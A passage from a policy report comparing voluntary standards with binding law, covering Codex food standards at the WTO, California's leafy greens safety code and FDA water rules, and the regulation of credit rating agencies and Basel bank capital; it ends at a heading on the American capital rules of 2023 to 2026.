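A government can challenge another's rule before a WTO panel and then, on appeal, before the Appellate Body. If the losing government keeps its rule, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Codex standards thus came with a duty, outside checking and a penalty, although Codex had not rewritten any of them.

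Before 1995, governments could also avoid the effects of a Codex standard by not accepting it. Under the WTO agreement, a standard carries legal weight as soon as Codex adopts it, even for governments that voted against it. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, argues that Codex standards now "strip national regulators of their discretion" even though they are not binding.

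The agreement mostly puts pressure on countries that are stricter than Codex. A stricter country may keep out another country's exports and so provoke a complaint, and its government can then be punished for protecting consumers too much. Governments are very unlikely to be punished for lax rules, because those let more food in and give exporters nothing to complain about.

### The beef hormones dispute

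Since 1988 the European Community had banned the use of hormones to make farm animals grow faster, and the ban covered imported meat. In 1995 Codex approved five of the six hormones in dispute between Europe and the United States. It set residue limits for two synthetic hormones and judged limits unnecessary for three that occur naturally in the human body (Food Law News, 1997). That October a British minister told Parliament that the limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). This was correct, but the United States and Canada could now cite the limits at the WTO.

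The first WTO panel ruled against the ban in 1997. It read the duty to base national rules on international standards as a duty to conform to them. The Appellate Body rejected that reading in 1998. It also held that a government does not have to defend its rule merely because the rule differs from Codex, since the complaining government must first make a case against it.

Europe still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It also lost on the sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard. So the general requirement for a risk assessment decided the case, and the Codex limits probably mattered less than governments had feared when they fought over them.

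The EU kept its ban anyway. The United States and Canada responded in 1999 with extra tariffs on European goods, and the conflict eased a decade later when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef. As a rich importer, the EU could afford the tariffs that came with staying stricter than Codex, but a smaller country that depended on its exports might have given in.

### The close votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission considered hormone limits in 1991 but did not adopt them. When the limits came up again in 1995, European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year. The Commission's report of the session records that their motion to postpone failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then requested a secret ballot, in which members adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. Fewer than a quarter of Codex's members had voted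 in favour.

The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promises of transparency and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several Community member states immediately distanced themselves from the threat.

The vote on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. By 2012 the proposed limits had been at the last step before adoption for two years. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92–41 for a secret ballot, 68–64 to hold a vote on adoption, and 69–67 to adopt the limits. This time the EU had asked for the secret ballot. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven countries abstained. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*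 (2012) reports "just two votes against", but 67 members voted against and the margin was two.

The most recent of these disputes concerned zilpaterol, another growth promoter. Leprêtre (2024) reports that Codex adopted limits for it in cattle in 2023.

| Standard | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% | 42 |
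| Natural mineral waters, 1997 | 33 | 31 | 10 | 52% | 43 |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% | 91 |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% | 92 |

None of these standards would have passed under a two-thirds rule. An outside evaluation proposed such a rule in 2002, but members never agreed to it. In 1999 they had agreed to vote only after efforts to reach consensus had failed, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Concept of "Consensus" and Its Application Within Codex* (2008). That history, written by the Codex secretariat, lists narrow votes in 1995 and 1997 but none in the following decade.

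Members voted less often, but some disagreements remained unresolved. In 1995 they voted 33 to 31 to postpone a decision on residue limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases cows' milk production, and in 1997 they postponed it again. Twenty years after the first vote, the limits were still at the last step before adoption, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

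### How the negotiations changed

Veggeland and Borgen studied the Codex committee that sets general principles for the other committees. They used attendance lists, documents and interviews, and observed its April 2001 meeting as members of Norway's delegation.

| Committee on General Principles | 1989 | 1992 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 23 | 19 | 54 | 57 |
| National representatives | 62 | 58 | 193 | 193 |
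| From foreign ministries | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The paper concludes that Codex became more political, and that most delegates in 2000 and 2001 came from diplomatic services or from ministries of trade, finance or foreign affairs. Its own counts contradict the second claim, with only 32 such delegates in 2000 (17% of the total) and 41 in 2001 (21%). If ten attended each of the earlier meetings, as the paper seems to say, their share was already 16% or 17% before the WTO existed. Many more governments were taking part by 2000, but these delegates were still a minority.

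The evidence on bargaining is better. In 2001 the committee discussed whether governments could act on incomplete evidence of harm and whether they could consider anything besides science. The United States and the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm exporters, wanted narrow rules that would leave little room for import restrictions, while the EU wanted broader ones. The sides were the same as in the WTO's talks on agriculture, and the committee could not agree. The WHO's representative had to remind delegates that they were discussing "a health issue with trade implications".

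Veggeland and Borgen infer that governments had started to judge each text by how it might be used against them in a trade dispute. This is plausible, but they observed only one meeting and had no similar observations from before 1995. Governments may also have taken the same sides in both places because they held the same views about regulation.

In their article on hard and soft law, Shaffer and Pollack argue more generally that when governments disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule, linking a non-binding text to a binding one can remove the flexibility that made the non-binding text easy to agree on. Governments may also use the non-binding text to contest what the binding rules mean, which makes those rules less certain. One of their main examples is genetically modified food, which divided the United States and Europe in both Codex and the WTO.

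Codex's records support the point about flexibility. In 1995 members had moved some quality requirements into advisory appendices so governments could accept a standard without them. Members then noticed that under another WTO agreement, even advisory provisions counted as a standard. France reserved its position on some of the cereal standards for this reason.

A hygiene code for milk had a similar problem. It took more than 12 years, largely because developing countries feared that small dairy farmers could not meet it. They were not reassured when told that the code was not mandatory, and they agreed only when Codex wrote a separate text for small farms. When the secretariat surveyed the chairs of Codex committees, one respondent wrote that WTO recognition "sometimes leads to unmovable contradictory positions".

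Governments had been able to disagree with a standard without obstructing it, but this arrangement also stopped working. In 1995 Codex adopted a principle that governments which accept the health assessment but object on other grounds may decline a standard without blocking it. European countries tried to delete this principle. Declining a standard would no longer protect them from a complaint, so they had good reason to prevent its adoption instead.

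During the zilpaterol debate, Britain proposed a footnote saying that trade in the treated meat should take place only by mutual agreement between the countries concerned. The footnote would have given up some of the standard's legal force in return for consensus. The proposal failed. Some members objected that it would create "second class standards", and others that it was unnecessary because trade always depends on both countries agreeing to it.

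The conflict also moved to earlier stages. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even listing the drug zilpaterol for scientific assessment, arguing that they would block any limit that followed. Codex listed it after an FAO lawyer pointed out that Codex had always listed drugs that met the criteria.

### Where consensus survived

Burkard (2012) warns in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that majority voting could undermine Codex's legitimacy and the universality of its standards. But the session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and more than 150 provisions on food additives. In 2013 Codex approved several hundred more provisions and reached consensus on a strategic plan, according to USDA's *36th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2013). In 2023 members adopted all the other texts on the agenda.

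All these texts had the same status at the WTO as the growth promoter limits, so legal weight alone can't explain the close votes. Three of the four standards in the table above concern drugs that make animals grow faster or leaner, which major exporters allow and the EU prohibits. The European ban was already seven years old when the WTO agreement took effect. The agreement probably made an existing conflict much harder to settle, but had less effect where governments wanted similar rules.

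### Strict countries and weak ones

The effect on protection depends partly on whether the stricter rules were useful. In 2023 members almost unanimously accepted JECFA's assessment of zilpaterol, yet 49 voted against the limits. Much of the opposition to growth promoters concerns farming methods and consumer preferences, so relaxing a ban might not make the meat less safe. But the assessments had gaps. Thailand and others objected that the zilpaterol limits covered only muscle, liver and kidney, even though people in some countries eat other organs. Codex had adopted the ractopamine limits before finishing its work on lung tissue.

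Critics also worry that some Codex standards are weaker than national rules. The campaign group Public Citizen points out that Codex allows cyclamates, sweeteners banned in the United States, and makes no special allowance for children's exposure to chemical residues. These examples show how Codex could be used against a country with stricter rules, but they do not show that the United States has lowered its protection as a result.

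Codex provides a ready-made set of rules for countries with few of their own. *International Food Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted over 3,300 Codex pesticide limits in 1991, compared with about 8,500 American ones. Some Codex standards can be stricter than those of even a fairly wealthy place. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety listed two such standards from 2012, on melamine in liquid infant formula and a mould toxin in dried figs.

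Some developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol made this argument for the limits on it. They wanted an international limit they could use to control imported meat. Others expected the limit to help them start using the drug, so the same standard could have opposite effects on different countries' rules.

How often either happens is largely unknown. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?*, which traces Codex standards through national laws, observes that Codex's influence on national policy "has not been closely examined". Those laws also would not show whether inspectors enforce the limits. The legal pressure on strict countries is therefore much better documented than the benefit to weak ones.

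The two groups can also want opposite things from Codex. When members failed to agree on the milk hormone in 1999, IATP's *Consumer Representatives Applaud a Decision Today* welcomed the outcome because governments would have "much more leeway" to decide for themselves. That leeway is valuable to a government with its own scientists and laboratories, but a government that relies on Codex for its limits is left without a limit for the hormone.

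## When the voluntary code is stricter than the law: leafy greens in California and Arizona

Nearly all lettuce growers in California and Arizona follow an industry code that is stricter than federal law. The code was eight years old when the federal government issued its first safety rules for produce farms in 2015, and the industry has tightened it since. Federal law lets growers keep the stricter code without having to defend it, whereas a country whose food rules are stricter than a Codex standard may have to defend them at the WTO.

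### The spinach outbreak and the marketing agreement

In 2006, Californian spinach contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium, made 204 people ill and killed three. USDA Economic Research Service's *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices* put the contaminated load at 1,002 pounds, compared with the 680 million pounds of fresh spinach Americans had eaten the year before. Investigators thought the contamination came from a single field, but the whole industry lost sales. Suslow, in *Standards for Irrigation and Foliar Contact Water*, reports that consumption of packaged spinach fell to 43% of its earlier level and that the outbreak cost more than $200 million.

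The industry and state legislators disagreed about how to prevent another outbreak. Within about four months the industry and state officials had drawn up the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement (LGMA), which took effect in 2007. *Food Safety Practices and Costs Under the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement* (Calvin, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) explains that officials had few legal tools for regulating farms and needed something in place before the next growing season. A marketing agreement binds only the companies that sign it, whereas a marketing order would have bound every grower in the region if growers had voted for it.

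The signatories are shippers, the companies that first sell the crop, and they must ensure their growers follow the code. This made high coverage easier to reach, because California had nearly 1,500 lettuce farms but only about 100 shippers in the agreement. Customers also pushed companies to join. In May 2007 Canada, the largest export market, announced that it would import Californian leafy greens only from members, and more companies then signed. Large grocery and restaurant chains came to buy only from certified growers, according to Food Safety News' *Produce industry lines up behind new agriculture water standards* (2019).

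Arizona, which supplies most of the winter crop, set up a nearly identical agreement. The two agreements cover about 99% of production in their states, which together grow about 94% of American lettuce. As a result, the voluntary code covers roughly 90% of the country's leafy greens.

Joining is voluntary, but members must accept government audits. Inspectors from the California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA) visit each shipper at least every six to eight weeks during its harvest season, and at least one visit is unannounced. Each audit has more than 300 checkpoints, 92 of them on water, according to The Packer's *California LGMA members adopt new water regulations*. Members pay for the audits through a levy, which was 1.5 cents a carton in 2012. Unlike large online platforms under the DSA, they cannot choose their auditor. The agreement therefore has much more outside checking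 than most voluntary codes, including the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme.

### From swimming beaches to lettuce fields

Irrigation water can carry dangerous microbes onto leaves that people eat raw. Testing for each microbe is difficult, so farms usually count generic *E. coli*, which is mostly harmless but whose presence suggests that faeces have reached the water. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for most food safety, published voluntary guidelines for farms, but they recommended only that water be "adequate".

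The California agreement replaced that word with numbers. For water sprayed on the crop, the geometric mean of the last five samples could not exceed 126 *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, and no single sample could exceed 235. (The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the five readings' product, is less affected by one very high reading than an ordinary average is.) The single-sample limit was 576 for drip or furrow irrigation, which mostly keeps water off the leaves.

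The industry took these limits from federal criteria for swimming water, which aimed to keep illness below eight cases per 1,000 swimmers at freshwater beaches. Suslow doubted they were relevant to irrigation. Swimmers swallow water directly, whereas bacteria on a lettuce leaf may die in the sun before harvest. But the limits came from a recognised authority and buyers accepted them, which mattered to an industry trying to win back customers.

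The code published by California LGMA (2013) still had the same limits. Growers generally had to test each water system at least monthly while using it. If the water failed, they had to stop spraying it on the crop until they had fixed the problem. They also had to test any crop it had touched for O157:H7 and *Salmonella* before harvest.

The Food Safety Modernization Act became law in January 2011, and FDA issued the Produce Safety Rule under it in November 2015. The rule used the same geometric mean of 126 for water applied directly to produce before harvest. Its upper limit was a "statistical threshold value" of 410, which about one sample in ten would be expected to exceed. Suppose four samples each contain 50 *E. coli* and a fifth contains 300. The geometric mean is about 72, but the fifth sample exceeds the Californian limit of 235. Twenty samples in the same proportions would have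 met both federal limits.

### Why FDA gave up its limits

FDA never enforced those limits. Farmers complained that the testing scheme did not suit rented land or rotating crops, and in March 2017 the agency said it was considering a simpler one. In 2019 it postponed the start to January 2022 for the largest farms and to later dates for smaller ones. In December 2021 it proposed to drop the limits and said it would not enforce them in the meantime. The final rule, FDA's *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing, and Holding of Produce* (2024), removed them for every crop except sprouts.

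Another reason was that *E. coli* levels in rivers and canals vary far more than FDA had assumed. The 2015 rule required farms using untreated surface water to collect 20 samples over two to four years, and then at least five a year. The precision of an average improves only with the square root of the number of samples, so water that varies three times as much needs nine times as many samples, or 180, for the same precision. In simulations, the rolling set of 20 samples took one to six years to show that water had become dirtier. Other research found that generic *E. coli* was a poor guide to whether dangerous microbes were present.

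Farms must instead assess in writing the risks from their water sources, pipes and canals, nearby land and other factors, and act on what they find by set deadlines. They must act fastest on certain hazards from neighbouring land, such as animal waste. They have to test their water only in some circumstances. The new duties began on 7 April 2025 for large farms and begin in 2026 and 2027 for smaller ones, according to CDFA.

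The new rule is less precise but may be at least as demanding. A farm beside a cattle yard could have passed the old test for years, but now it has to address the risk from the yard. The change is also more credible because FDA had evidence about the specific test it dropped, rather than a general complaint about costs. The new rule's weakness is that farms assess their own risks, and an inspector will find it harder to challenge a poor assessment than a reading above 126. FDA estimated that the change would cost about $17.5 million a year and bring benefits of about $10.3 million, plus others it could not quantify.

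### The stricter rules of 2019

In 2018, while FDA was reconsidering, two outbreaks of E. coli O157:H7 in romaine lettuce made 210 and 62 people ill (Food Processing, *More stringent food safety practices for leafy greens*, 2019). Investigators found outbreak strains in irrigation water. On 19 April 2019 the California board voted to stop growers spraying untreated surface water on their crops shortly before harvest.

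California LGMA (2019) divides water into two types. Type A is unlikely to contain signs of faeces, because soil has filtered it or someone has treated it. Type B is everything else, including untreated water from canals and reservoirs. In the 21 days before harvest, growers may spray only Type A water or Type B water that they have treated and tested. Before those 21 days, they may still spray untreated water that passes a test.

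Under the new limits, when a grower first checks a system fed by a public or private supplier, at least two of three samples must contain no detectable *E. coli*, and the third may contain at most 10. The old limit for a single sample was more than 23 times as high.

| Rule for water sprayed on crops | Average (per 100 ml) | Upper limit (per 100 ml) | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California code, original limits | 126 | 235 in any sample | State audits |
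| Federal rule, 2015 | 126 | 410 (statistical threshold) | None |
| California code, 2019, supplied water in the last 21 days | None set | None detected in two of three samples, at most 10 in the other | State audits |
| Federal rule, 2024 | None set | None set | FDA and state inspections, from 2025 |

The ban on untreated water is probably more important than the numbers, because safety no longer depends on a sample catching contamination. According to a trade association's column in Quality Assurance Magazine, the new assumption is that surface water is risky even when it tests clean. Arizona accepted nearly identical guidelines that August.

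### Why the law became a floor

Customers gave the industry a commercial reason to keep its code stricter than the federal rule. Members had little legal need for the stricter code, since FDA formally recognised in 2017 that the two agreements were aligned with the Produce Safety Rule. But a shipper that lost its certification would lose buyers who accept only certified greens, even if federal law still allowed it to sell. Slott (2025), in *U.S. Lettuce Industry Toughens Safety Mandates Amid FDA Chaos*, reports that the California agreement meets monthly with a group of buyers that includes Walmart, Kroger and Costco, although its chief executive, Tim York, said that persuading buyers to insist on certified produce is still a challenge.

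Growers also suffer from one another's mistakes, because shoppers can't tell one farm's romaine from another's and an outbreak hurts sales for everyone. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but their industry's code did not make members cleaner than other firms. Lettuce growers had the advantage that state inspectors were already visiting every member when the federal rule arrived, so a grower who paid for cleaner water could be fairly confident that competitors were paying as well.

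York also points out that FDA has to set a minimum that farms in all 50 states can meet, while a code for a few similar crops in two states can be stricter. York concedes that most of the small growers still outside the agreement cannot afford its testing, and if the code had been the law, some of them might have had to stop growing leafy greens.

The federal water rule was not enforced for most of this period, so the case shows that a pending law did not weaken the code, but there has been little time to see the effect of an enforced one. The early signs are good, since California LGMA (2024) made only minor changes to its water requirements after FDA's final rule and added new requirements for cleaning harvest equipment. In April 2026 it opened a consultation on its water rules, according to Western Growers' *LGMA Metrics* (2026).

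### What the federal rule added and displaced

The Produce Safety Rule added little in the field for farms already in the agreements, and mainly affected everyone else. Tomatoes and cantaloupes had their own safety programmes, but many other crops had no comparable code. The rule also covers packing houses and coolers, which the California agreement leaves out, and foreign farms that export to the United States.

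The rule has large exemptions. It does not cover crops that people rarely eat raw, such as potatoes, or farms that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year, adjusted for inflation. Farms with less than $500,000 in food sales, also adjusted, can qualify for lighter duties if they sell mostly to consumers or to local shops and restaurants.

The federal rule placed a legal duty on leafy greens farms outside California and Arizona, but it probably displaced a stricter alternative for them. The Department of Agriculture had been considering a national marketing agreement, with audits like California's, since 2009. It dropped the proposal in December 2013, after Congress had given the job of regulating farms to FDA. Congress also barred FDA from requiring outside audits of farms' safety plans.

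### What the code costs

Calvin and colleagues interviewed seven Californian companies about their practices in 2012. The companies found it hard to separate safety from ordinary farm work, and only six could give figures for the same five costs.

| Measured cost | Average share |
|---|---|
| Food safety staff | 38% |
| Harvest foremen's time on food safety | 32% |
| Audits | 17% |
| Crops left unharvested because of animals | 11% |
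| Water testing | 2% |

The argument over the federal rule was mostly about water limits, but testing was the smallest cost. Members spent most of the money on staff who supervised the work and kept records, many of whom they would still need under the federal rule. Relaxing only the water tests would therefore have saved them little. However, these figures predate the 2019 rules, and treating canal water may cost much more than testing it.

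All seven companies were large, so the shares are weak evidence about small farms. The companies had to meet an average of 4.6 audit standards, because buyers often demanded their own. Six of the seven applied the code to all their other crops and the seventh to all but one, so the code's influence extends beyond leafy greens.

The code seems to have changed what growers did. An earlier survey of 49 firms found that the share testing their water monthly rose from 76% in 2006 to 100% in 2007, while the average number of tests rose from 11 a month to 52. Spending on food safety rose by 188% in that survey and by 127% in another. Some of this would have happened anyway after such a damaging outbreak. In the second survey, food safety costs were about 1% of crop revenue. At that share, Slott's figure of $21,500 an acre would imply revenue of more than $2 million an acre, so it cannot be right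 and is probably an average per farm.

### Whether the lettuce became safer

The outbreak record shows no clear improvement. Between 1996 and the spinach outbreak, investigators traced 24 outbreaks to leafy greens, and O157:H7 caused 20 of them. The two romaine outbreaks of 2018 together made 272 people ill, more than the spinach outbreak did. More O157:H7 outbreaks followed in the autumns of 2019 and 2020. But laboratories have become better at linking scattered cases, so a rise in recorded outbreaks does not necessarily mean that the food is more dangerous.

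The 2018 outbreaks also had different lessons for the agreement. York says investigators traced one to a farm in Santa Barbara County that was not a member. The other involved lettuce from around Yuma in Arizona, where nearly everyone is a member. The code then allowed growers to spray untreated canal water if it passed the *E. coli* test, so a grower could comply fully and still contaminate a crop. The industry was right to change that rule.

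A much larger outbreak in 2026 provides little evidence about either agreement, because FDA's *Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) links it to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. *Patient count for parasite outbreak linked to lettuce tops 10,000* (Beach, 2026) reports cases in 17 states, caused by the parasite *Cyclospora*. The agreements cover 90% of the leafy greens grown in the United States, but they don't cover the imported greens that Americans also eat.

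Tests of the crop itself would be better evidence than outbreaks, which are rare and hard to trace. Since 2023 the California agreement has collected results from more than 40,000 tests for dangerous microbes, covering 75,000 acres of romaine. These could show which practices go with cleaner lettuce, but not what the 2019 water rules achieved, because the collection began four years later.

Some stricter practices may have done harm without making food safer. After 2006, buyers and auditors worried that wild animals were carrying O157:H7 into fields, and they pressed growers to clear the surrounding vegetation. *Comanaging Fresh Produce for Nature Conservation and Food Safety* (Karp, Gennet and colleagues, 2015) compared land-use maps of California's Central Coast with about 250,000 tests of produce, water and rodents. It found no more contamination near natural vegetation, except where the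 vegetation was suitable for grazing livestock. Dangerous *E. coli* in produce became more than ten times as common between 2007 and 2013, and increased most on farms where growers had removed vegetation. Farms with contamination problems may have cleared more land, so this does not prove that clearing increased contamination, but it is strong evidence against clearing as a safety measure.

The code warns growers against treating food safety and conservation as opposites. In August 2013 the California board revised its rules on animals in fields, partly to reduce the damage to the environment, as Perishable News' *Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement Adopts Significant Changes To Metrics* (2013) reports. But the code is only a minimum, so a buyer can still require bare ground around a field by contract.

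## Tightening after a crisis and loosening later: credit ratings and bank capital

Governments keep changing rules after they become law. The record is longest in finance, where governments usually rewrite the rules after a crisis and then face years of pressure to relax them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union replaced a voluntary code for credit rating agencies with a law, which it has since made stricter. Regulators also raised capital requirements for banks, but US regulators are now about to lower them for the largest banks.

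### The 2004 code for rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion, on a fixed scale, of how likely a borrower is to repay. The safest borrowers get AAA, or "triple-A". Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so the agencies have a reason to please them.

In December 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are securities regulators, published the *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*, which was voluntary. IOSCO later observed that few jurisdictions had laws on rating agencies at the time. The code has 52 provisions, which each agency was supposed to put into a code of its own. For example, employees who worked on ratings should not discuss fees with clients, and an agency should separate its ratings legally and operationally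 from any consulting business.

The code worked by "comply or explain". An agency could depart from a provision if it published where and why it did so and how it still met the provision's aim. This suited an industry with both global companies and tiny local ones. But nobody had the authority to reject a bad explanation. Investors could punish an agency by ignoring its ratings, but this was difficult because three agencies dominated the market and many investment rules referred to their ratings.

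### What European supervisors found

The EU chose to rely on the code. In March 2005 the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a group of national supervisors, advised against legislation. The European Commission agreed in January 2006, but warned that it might legislate if agencies complied poorly or the market failed. The three large agencies and a smaller one, DBRS, agreed to meet CESR once a year, send it an annual public letter listing their deviations from the code, and explain any serious incident.

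In its first report, CESR (2006) concluded that the four agencies' codes followed IOSCO's "to a large extent". It also listed several important deviations and checked them again in a second report, CESR (2008).

| Provision | 2006 | May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating staff stay out of fee discussions | DBRS, Fitch and Moody's allowed exceptions | Moody's complied; DBRS and Fitch did not |
| Other businesses are legally separate | S&P kept them in the same company | S&P still did not comply |
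| Agency discloses each client's non-rating fees as a proportion of its rating fees | Moody's gave only an overall figure | Moody's complied |
| Rating staff do not own a client's securities | DBRS exempted those bought before joining | DBRS complied |
| Agency clearly marks ratings the borrower did not request | All four fell short | DBRS, Fitch and Moody's still fell short |

So public reporting led to some corrections, mostly where they cost little. S&P did not put its ratings business into a separate company, which would have had substantial tax and accounting consequences. Fitch told CESR that its free website showed which ratings borrowers had not requested, but CESR tried several times to find this information there and failed.

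Under "comply or explain", CESR could not call these deviations breaches. It mainly compared documents, because it had "neither the resources nor formal powers" to check the agencies' daily work. For information about that work, it relied on the agencies themselves and about 17 survey replies. None of the respondents had ever negotiated fees with a rating analyst, although three agencies' codes allowed it in some cases, so conduct may have been better than the codes suggested. Respondents also admitted that investors could not check whether agencies followed their codes.

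Germany's regulator had identified 12 agencies besides these four. They operated only in Germany, most were small, and ten had not adopted or published a code based on IOSCO's.

Some respondents to the 2006 survey thought that agencies did a good job when they first rated complex mortgage-related securities but had too few staff to monitor them afterwards, an answer that now looks important.

### Why the crisis discredited the code

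Banks made these securities by pooling thousands of loans and selling the right to the repayments in slices. Investors in the top slice got paid first, so they lost money only if losses on the pool were very large. Agencies gave many top slices a triple-A rating, even when the loans were American "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit records.

An invented example shows how such a rating could go wrong. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a default wipes out the loan. The top slice loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 0.08%. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump, and each loan has a 46% chance of default in a slump and a 6% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the top slice now loses money in almost every slump,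 so its risk of loss is about 10%. A rating that assumed independent defaults would understate that risk by a factor of more than 100.

An agency could have made this mistake while following every rule on fees and consulting. The code did call for "rigorous" methods that could "where possible" be tested against past results, but subprime securities had too short a history for a good test. In May 2008, CESR found no evidence that regulation would have prevented the problems with subprime ratings. It proposed an international body to set standards and "name and shame" agencies that broke them, with regulation only if this failed.

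Six months later, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, the Commission proposed a law anyway. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) blamed the agencies for underestimating the risk of these securities and for downgrading them too slowly. It still called IOSCO's newly revised code the global benchmark for what agencies should do. It objected mainly that some provisions were too abstract and that nobody could enforce them. The Commission considered a monitoring body much like CESR's, but rejected it because it would have lacked legal force.

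The crisis therefore did more to discredit voluntary oversight than to prove that breaches of the code had caused the bad ratings. The Commission had a sound case for enforcement, because known deviations from the code remained after two rounds of public criticism, but a weaker case that enforcement would make ratings more accurate.

### What the regulation kept, strengthened and dropped

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009*, adopted in September 2009, let banks and insurers use an agency's ratings to satisfy EU rules only if the agency had registered with a national supervisor. Few agencies could do without that market, so losing registration was a serious threat.

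| Subject | 2004 code | 2009 regulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee discussions | Rating staff should not take part | Rating staff must not take part | Carried over and made binding |
| Consulting | Legally separate from ratings | Banned for clients the agency rates | Strengthened |
| Design of complex securities | No specific ban on advice | Analysts may not recommend designs | Added |
| Time with one client | Teams should "promote continuity" and avoid bias | Four years for lead analysts, five for other analysts, seven for those who approve ratings | Strengthened |
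| Notice to the borrower | Before the rating, "where feasible and appropriate" | At least 12 hours before publication | Made precise |
| Gifts from clients | Small non-cash gifts allowed | None allowed | Strengthened |
| Non-rating fees | Proportion disclosed for each client | Services disclosed for each client, and fees only for the whole agency | Weakened |
| Legal separation of other businesses | Required where they might conflict with ratings | No general requirement | Dropped |
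| Deviations | Allowed with an explanation | No such option | Dropped |

The regulation also required independent directors, added a symbol to ratings of complex securities, and barred agencies from rating a product if they lacked good enough data. The data rule comes closest to addressing the problem in the loan pool example. Some changes addressed specific complaints about the code. German insurers had warned that its wording on notice to borrowers would let an agency give them almost no time to reply, and the law set a number of hours.

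The two weakened or dropped requirements on agencies' other businesses mattered less once the law banned consulting for rated clients. Agencies with fewer than 50 employees could ask for exemptions from the rules on independent directors, compliance staff and rotating analysts. Overall, the rules clearly became more ambitious as they gained legal force. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because many agencies already followed much of the code.

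The 2009 text left penalties to each country. In 2011 a new EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), took over supervision, and the European Union added a list of infringements and a method for calculating fines. Fines can reach 20% of an agency's yearly turnover but have been far smaller in practice. Fitch paid about €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021, both over conflicts of interest involving shareholders. The European Union's *Regulation 2013/462* (2013) also let investors sue an agency that broke the rules intentionally or through gross negligence.

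Supervisors are not allowed to interfere with the content of a rating, because governments might otherwise protect their own debt from downgrades. They can check for conflicts of interest and poor records much more easily than for a bad forecast. Borrowers still pay for most ratings.

### How the Basel agreements measure risk

Ratings matter to bank regulators because they can help determine how much capital a bank needs. Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors or lenders. If a bank has $100 of loans and $8 of capital, it can lose up to $8 and still repay its depositors and lenders.

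The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has agreed on three main sets of capital standards. The standards bind banks only when countries write them into their own rules. The Committee publicly grades how closely members have followed the standards, but it cannot impose penalties. In 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade.

Basel I, agreed in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, which they calculated by multiplying each asset by a weight for its type. Government bonds from rich countries had a weight of 0%, most home mortgages 50% and company loans 100%. A bank with 50 billion of each therefore had 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 billion of risk-weighted assets, and needed 6 billion of capital. The weights were so crude that a loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to the riskiest.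 Banks could charge riskier companies more interest, so they had a reason to prefer lending to them.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, tried to fix this by letting banks use credit ratings or, with permission, their own models. A bank that used ratings gave triple-A mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, so it needed $1.6 million of capital for every $100 million it held. If the agency then cut the rating to BB, the risk weight rose to 350% and the bank needed $28 million. Overoptimistic ratings left banks with too little capital before the crisis, and downgrades then raised their requirements at the worst time.

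Basel III followed in 2010. It raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, mainly money from ordinary shareholders, from about 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. A 2.5% buffer brought the normal requirement to 7%, and the largest banks had to hold more. Basel III also added a limit on borrowing that ignored risk weights.

### The output floor

Banks still used their own models, and supervisors found that different banks gave similar loans very different risk weights. A bank gained by choosing a model that produced low weights. In December 2017 the Committee agreed an output floor, which requires a bank that uses its own models to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets it would have under the standard method.

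Take a bank whose models give 60 billion, against 100 billion under the standard method:

Floor: 0.725 × 100 billion = 72.5 billion

Requirement without the floor: 0.07 × 60 billion = 4.2 billion

Requirement with the floor: 0.07 × 72.5 billion = 5.075 billion

The bank needs 875 million more in capital, an increase of about 21%. A bank whose models give 80 billion is above the floor and needs no extra capital.

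The floor limits what a bank can gain from a favourable model, but brings back some of Basel I's crudeness. If the bank in the example swaps a risky loan for a safer one with the same standard weight, its requirement doesn't change. The floor also depends on the standard method, so a government can lower some standard weights and still truthfully report a floor of 72.5%. If this reduces the bank's total under the standard method from 100 billion to 90 billion, the floor falls to 65.25 billion and the requirement to about 4.57 billion.

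### The American version, 2023 to 2026

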